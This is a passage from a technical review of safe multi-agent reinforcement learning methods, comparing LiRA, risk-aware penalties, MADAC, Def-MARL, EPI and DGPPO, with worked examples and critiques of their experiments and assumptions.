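LiRA uses a single multiplier λ and learns a share s_i for each agent. The shares add up to 1, and agent i is penalized N × λ × s_i for each unit of team cost. Separate multipliers wouldn't give the same result, because if they start equal and are all updated from the same team cost, they stay equal.

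To choose the shares, LiRA copies the current state of training and runs several short trials from it. It adjusts the shares to increase the total reward and discards the trials. In a task with three buildings that share a limit on electricity use, it ran eight trials of two updates each before every ten real updates.

Two of the three buildings were too cold, so using less cooling saved electricity and made them more comfortable. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, LiRA gave these two buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387 and gave the third, which was already too warm, 0.218. Over three seeds, the total comfort score improved from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510 with LiRA.

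The average excess electricity was 28.73 kWh, just under the limit of 28.76. But the standard deviation across the three seeds was 7.48, so at least one seed must have exceeded the limit by more than 4 kWh. Cao and colleagues also tried six nearby settings for LiRA. The average exceeded the limit in all six, and in three, comfort was worse than with equal shares.

They report higher average rewards in three other tasks. With 400 agents managing an inventory, the gain was under 1%, and one of the two costs stayed above its limit. With four simulated cars, the total reward rose by 29%, and safety events fell from 1.02 to 0.89 per thousand steps, below the limit of 1. The 29% gain is uncertain because rewards varied so much between the six seeds.

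LiRA's shares are the same in every state, which would be a serious limitation for robots carrying a load. Which robot needs to push sideways depends on where the obstacle is, but LiRA would always charge the same robot the most.

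## Violations that remain when the average cost is within the limit

LiRA, like most of the methods so far, limits expected cost. A team can meet such a limit and still occasionally do serious harm. Suppose a warehouse robot has no cost in 19 episodes out of 20, but crashes and gets stuck in the other, at a cost of 100. Its average cost is 100/20 = 5, so it meets a limit of 5. The table compares it with two other robots that have the same average.

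| Robot's cost | Average cost | Violation rate | Average of the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in every episode | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 in half of the episodes | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 in one episode out of 20 | 5 | 5% | 100 |

All three robots count as equally safe under a limit on expected cost. The robot with rare crashes looks safest by violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation), although its bad episodes are by far the worst. A designer therefore has to decide whether the frequency or the severity of violations matters more.

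Rare crashes are also easy to miss in tests. In ten test episodes, the robot with rare crashes has a 60% chance of not crashing at all, which would give it a measured cost of zero. Testers would need 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

### Limiting how often violations happen and how bad they are

*Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) examines what the usual penalty enforces. Its motivating example is a group of buildings that share a power grid connection. An agent manages each building's energy use, and the voltage at the shared connection must stay within bounds.

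Let C(x) be the amount by which state x exceeds the safe range, so that C(x) ≤ 0 means the state is safe. The usual method subtracts λC(x) from each agent's reward. If training converges, the discounted average of C is at most zero. But C is negative in safe states, so time spent in them can offset time spent in unsafe ones. Without discounting, 19 steps with C = −1 offset one step with C = 19.

Tabas and colleagues keep the primal-dual method and change only the penalty. To limit how often violations happen, they replace C(x) with

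I[C(x) ≥ α] − δ

where I is 1 if the violation is at least α and 0 otherwise. The multiplier now rises when the agents spend more than a share δ of their time in violation. A very safe step counts no more than a barely safe one, so it can't compensate for a large violation. The multiplier can also fall again, which it can't do under a limit of zero, but only because δ is positive.

The new limit applies to a share of discounted time rather than a share of episodes. With δ = 0.1, agents could violate the constraint in a tenth of the steps of every episode and still meet the limit, even though every episode would contain a violation. Early steps also count for more. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, and agents that are safe until step 230 could violate the constraint at every step after that and still meet the limit. Tabas and colleagues therefore call this a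 near-term guarantee.

To limit how bad violations are, they use the penalty

max(0, C(x) − α) − δ

This bounds the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of C over the worst share 1 − β of the discounted time:

CVaR ≤ α + δ / (1 − β)

Suppose β = 0.9, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so the average excess of C over α is at most 0.05. Even if all of that excess falls in the worst tenth of the time, it averages 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 there, so C averages at most 1 in that tenth. The bound is tightest when α is the value of C that separates the worst tenth from the rest. Tabas and colleagues estimated that value by first training with α = 0.

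The tests of both penalties used two simulated agents whose landmarks lay outside the joint safe region, so the agents couldn't both arrive safely. In five training runs with α = δ = 0.1, the frequency penalty brought the agents to a safe policy faster than the ordinary penalty did. In the CVaR test, the ordinary penalty made the agents give up reward to reach a lower risk than required. The ordinary penalty thus suited neither risk target, as one would expect if the average has no fixed relation to the tail. The tests involved only two agents and one simple constraint, so they don't show how the penalties would work in a large team.

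### States from which a violation is unavoidable

Li and Azizan criticise discounted limits for not ensuring safety at all times. They also point out that some states are safe now but will lead to a violation whatever the agents do.

For example, a robot drives towards a wall at a speed of 4 cells per step. At each step it can reduce its speed by 1 before it moves. The table shows its distance from the wall if it brakes as hard as it can.

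| Step | Speed | Distance, starting at 6 | Distance, starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the robot is five cells from the wall and moving too fast to stop, it hasn't violated the constraint yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Training it to earn reward from there makes little sense, and a penalty at the crash comes three steps too late. The robot has to avoid reaching that position at that speed.

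A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which the agents can remain forever. Li and Azizan identify it with a safety value. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, here the distance to the wall. For a joint policy that starts in x, the safety value is

V_h(x) = the smallest value of γ_h^(t+1) h(x_t) over all future steps t

With γ_h = 0.9, the robot that starts at 5 has a safety value of 0.9⁴ × (−1), or about −0.66, and the robot that starts at 6 has a value of 0. Discounting moves the value of a late violation closer to 0 but can't make it positive, so the sign of the exact value shows whether the policy ever breaks the constraint. A policy can meet a discounted cost limit and still break the constraint, because the discounted cost of a late violation can be small enough to fit within the limit.

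### Two policies for each agent

In Li and Azizan's method, each agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy. The agents first improve their safety policies one after another, each picking the action that leads to the highest safety value given the others' latest policies. As in QMIX, no agent has to compare all the joint actions.

The agents then improve their task policies, again in turn. Inside the current invariant set, each agent picks the most rewarding action that keeps the whole team in the set. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy. An agent always has at least one permitted action, because its existing action remains safe after the earlier agents have updated. Checking the next state of the whole team also avoids the error in MACPO's cost bound. For example, a van can't block a car's lane without accounting for the harm to the car.

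Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a point where no agent can improve the safety value by changing only its own policy. The task policies converge to a constrained Nash equilibrium, which Li and Azizan call a generalised Nash equilibrium.

Neither result guarantees the best joint policy. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a hole. They avoid the hole if both step left, but they drop the beam if only one does. If both robots' safety policies go straight ahead, neither robot can improve safety alone, so the method treats the state as unrecoverable even though stepping left together would avoid the hole. Li and Azizan acknowledge that such states exist, and their method maximises the safety value there instead of pursuing reward.

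The proofs also require finitely many states and actions, as well as exact calculations. MADAC, the version for neural networks, has neither, and Li and Azizan state that it doesn't inherit the strict convergence guarantees. In their safety value, discounting pulls every positive margin towards zero as t grows, so every state in the invariant set has an exact value of 0, whether the robot is far from the wall or just touching it. A tiny negative error in the network's estimate is therefore enough to exclude a safe state from the set.

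MADAC also brings back a multiplier for each agent, which it updates by

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − β × average safety value)

where β is the learning rate. The exact safety value is never positive, so with perfect estimates this multiplier could never fall. That is the same problem as with a cost limit of zero. Li and Azizan note that their method also works with other forms of the safety value, including a common one that adds the term (1 − γ_h)h(x). Safe states can then have positive values, but so can a state with a violation far in the future.

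The MADAC experiments used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant), each divided among agents in two ways, with five seeds per task. The constraints limited speed and posture, and the Ant also had to avoid walls. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its violations were similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian's on HalfCheetah and less frequent on the other two robots. MACPO failed to learn a policy without violations even on HalfCheetah, the simplest of the three.

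Part of MADAC's gain in reward probably comes from HASAC, the unconstrained method it builds on, rather than from how it handles safety. HASAC reuses stored experience, while the two baselines learn only from fresh data. On the Ant task, HASAC also earned far more reward than HAPPO, its counterpart without stored data. MADAC broke the speed limits heavily early in training on HalfCheetah, so its requirement that the limits hold at all times applies to the final policy, not to the learning process.

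### The epigraph form

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) proposed Def-MARL in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The method requires zero violations but uses no multiplier. It minimises a task cost J (the negative of reward) subject to h ≤ 0, where h is the worst violation by any agent at any future step. Positive values of h are therefore unsafe, unlike in Li and Azizan's notation.

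The method first introduces a budget z for the task cost. Minimising J is the same as finding the smallest budget that some safe policy can meet:

minimise z subject to h(π) ≤ 0 and J(π) ≤ z

Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h and J − z is at most zero. This splits the problem into two parts. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given budget:

minimise over π: max( h(π), J(π) − z )

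The outer problem finds the smallest z for which this minimum is zero or less. In the following invented example, a team can choose between three policies. The table shows the values of max(h, J − z).

| Budget z | Fast (J = 4, h = 2) | Careful (J = 7, h = −0.5) | Idle (J = 12, h = −3) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Fast |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Careful |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Careful |
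| 10 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | Careful |
| 15 | 2 | −0.5 | −3 | Idle |

The smallest workable budget is 7, and the careful policy has the lowest cost of the safe policies. With a budget of 3, the team picks the unsafe policy because no safe policy comes close to meeting it. With a budget of 15, the team is already well within budget, so it keeps adding safety and ends up idle.

Like Def-MARL, CMIX uses a target for the return and the smallest margin, but Def-MARL searches for the target and uses the worst violation directly instead of a penalty.

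The budget z avoids the large updates that a multiplier can cause. When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier λ can only grow, and the gradient from each violation grows in proportion to it. At λ = 100, that gradient is a hundred times as large as at λ = 1. The budget is subtracted from J, so a large z doesn't enlarge the gradient.

A central program trains the agents' policies for many different budgets, but when the agents act, they have to find the right budget without a central computer. Zhang and colleagues prove that they can. The team's worst violation is the largest of the agents' individual worst violations, so it is at most zero exactly when each agent's worst violation is at most zero. Each agent can therefore check its own part of the condition.

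The Def-MARL paper compares its method with penalty and Lagrangian methods on eight tasks in two simulators. It reports that Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious baselines and performed as well as the most aggressive ones, with the same settings on every task. The baselines needed different settings for different tasks and trained unstably. In flights with small Crazyflie drones, Def-MARL completed two cooperative tasks with safety and success rates of 100%. The flights compared it only with forms of model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the system, so they don't show how a Lagrangian method would have done. A perfect record is also weak evidence unless it comes from many trials. After 20 flights without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

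Earlier single-agent studies also found that performance dropped sharply when a Lagrangian method had a cost limit of zero. But a zero limit doesn't always ruin training, as MAPPO-Lagrangian's wins in the StarCraft tests show.

### Continuous time and a computed budget

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that act at irregular intervals. Its method, EPI, learns a value function from a differential equation, which is difficult when the function has jumps. Hard constraints create such jumps. For the robot that brakes before a wall, the best achievable task cost is finite at a distance of 6 but infinite at a distance of 5, where no safe policy exists. The epigraph value max(h, J − z) changes gradually as the robot gets closer.

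The budget changes along the way. Without discounting, it falls by exactly the task cost that the agents have incurred, so a team that starts with 7 and spends 2 has 5 left. With discounting, it follows

z′ = −l − z ln γ

where l is the current task cost per unit of time. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting value function exists and is the only solution of their equation. This doesn't prove that a trained network finds it, or that the trained agents are safe.

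Earlier epigraph methods draw the budget z at random during training and search for its best value at every step when the agents act. EPI instead computes z during training from two networks, one that predicts the future task cost and one that predicts the worst future violation. If the predicted violation is zero or less, the smallest workable z equals the predicted task cost. If it is positive, no budget can make the state safe, and EPI sets z to its upper limit. The trained policies don't need z, so the agents don't have to search for it when they act.

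In effect, EPI reduces the violation when it predicts one and reduces task cost otherwise. In a run on one task, z stayed at its upper limit early on because the agents kept reaching unsafe states. Later z switched back and forth, and by the end it followed the falling task cost.

Wang and colleagues tested EPI on six navigation and pursuit tasks with two or three trained agents, and on divided HalfCheetah and Ant robots that had to avoid walls. The violation rate was the share of 100 test episodes with any violation. The baselines were MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an earlier epigraph method and a barrier-function method. EPI had nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario. Wang and colleagues published these rates only as plots.

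On two tasks, training EPI with too low a budget greatly increased violations and reduced task cost only slightly. Training it with too high a budget reduced violations but raised task cost. Both results match the invented example above.

Wang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agents' movement. With a variance of 0.1, EPI worked almost as well as it did without disturbances, but at variances of 0.5 and 1.0, training became unstable or failed. EPI has no model of uncertainty, so it can't account for such disturbances.

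### Learning a barrier function

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, proposed DGPPO, which limits how fast agents may approach danger. A control barrier function B is negative or zero in a set of safe states, and the agents must choose actions that satisfy a condition such as

B(next state) ≤ 0.9 × B(current state)

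If B is now −2, it can rise to at most −1.8 at the next step and −1.62 at the one after. The agents can use up only a tenth of the remaining margin at each step, so B never crosses zero.

Finding a barrier function B for which such actions always exist is hard, especially when the agents' neighbours keep changing. The worst future violation under any fixed policy is a valid barrier function, so DGPPO can learn B by observing what happens under the current policy, without knowing the equations of motion.

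Many barrier methods add a filter that corrects unsafe actions, but this requires known dynamics and a policy that already performs the task. DGPPO instead trains the policy to satisfy the barrier condition. Each step reduces task cost if the condition holds and reduces the violation otherwise, much like Chen and colleagues' algorithm without multipliers. Under this rule alone, a single unsafe state would make the program discard what it had learned about task cost in the safe states, so DGPPO keeps the part of that information that doesn't conflict with safety.

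Averaging the barrier condition's margin over states would let safe states offset unsafe ones. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 in 19 states and fails by 1.9 in one. The average margin is zero, even though one state violates the condition. DGPPO therefore counts safe states as zero and averages only the violations, which gives 1.9/20 = 0.095 in this example, and it requires that average to be zero.

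Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO in three simulation engines. They report that its safety rate was near 100%, as high as that of the most conservative baselines, and that it performed tasks as well as methods without safety constraints. As with Def-MARL, they used one set of hyperparameters throughout, while existing methods needed different settings for different tasks.

### Conflicting results for the same baselines

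These papers report conflicting results for the other methods. MACPO was the least safe constrained method in Li and Azizan's tests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it prevented violations well but was so cautious that its agents sometimes retreated into corners. Wang and colleagues also found that the earlier epigraph method often got stuck in poor solutions and that the barrier method was conservative. The Def-MARL and DGPPO papers, which they cite for these two baselines, report strong performance for both.

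Some of the disagreement may come from how the baselines were adapted. Wang and colleagues converted all their main baselines to continuous time, which could have harmed methods designed for fixed time steps. The tasks and implementations also differed, and each group found that its own method did best.

Small differences in violation rates mean little. A method that never breaks the constraint in 100 test episodes could still have a true violation rate of up to 3%, and a difference between two and five violations could easily be due to chance.

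### What the agents and designers need to know

All of these methods need more information about safety than a count of collisions. The table shows what the published versions assume.

| Method | Movement of the system | Constraint function | What an agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed penalties | may be random | distance above or below the limit | its own state |
| MADAC | deterministic in the main proofs | distance above or below the limit | the full state |
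| Def-MARL | deterministic | calculated from each agent's observation | its surroundings and messages |
| EPI | deterministic and smooth | smooth function of the state | its local surroundings |
| DGPPO | deterministic but unknown | calculated from each agent's observation | objects within sensing range |

Agents can use a distance to judge how close they are to a violation, but some harms have no distance to measure. For example, a StarCraft unit is either alive or dead. The robot tests by Wang and colleagues use a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 near a wall, which doesn't meet the smoothness assumption in their theory.

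Li and Azizan extend their proofs to random movement by requiring safety after every outcome with a positive probability. This condition is so strict that a drone's state is outside the invariant set if a gust of wind has even a one-in-a-billion chance of blowing the drone into a wall.

The epigraph methods also work best if some policy can avoid all violations. In a battle where the team always loses at least one unit, no budget is workable, so the agents reduce the worst violation and ignore the task. As with SafeDiSTL's cost, a second crash as bad as the first does not increase the measured violation.

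EPI needs additional networks to predict movement and task cost. Wang and colleagues chose the weights of its three training losses by grid search, and making any one weight 20 times larger worsened the results.

### Disturbed observations

A policy that was safe in tests can become unsafe if its observations are wrong. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested this on several representative safe multi-agent algorithms by adding small, bounded errors to the observations of only some agents after training. The team's safety cost rose substantially, and by more than under earlier kinds of disturbance, while its task reward stayed close to normal.

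The paper suggests that safety training may contribute to this weakness, because agents that rely on one another to stay within shared limits behave more predictably and are therefore easier to mislead. Teammates can sometimes compensate for a disturbed agent, but the disturbances in the study were deliberately chosen to make this hard.

It also derives an upper bound on the increase in cost. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. Actual costs may grow more slowly. The study assumes an adversary who knows the full state and the algorithms, so its results describe a worst case, not ordinary sensor noise.

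Because reward hardly changes, an operator who monitors only task performance would miss the problem. The operator would have to measure safety cost separately, preferably with sensors that the agents don't use.
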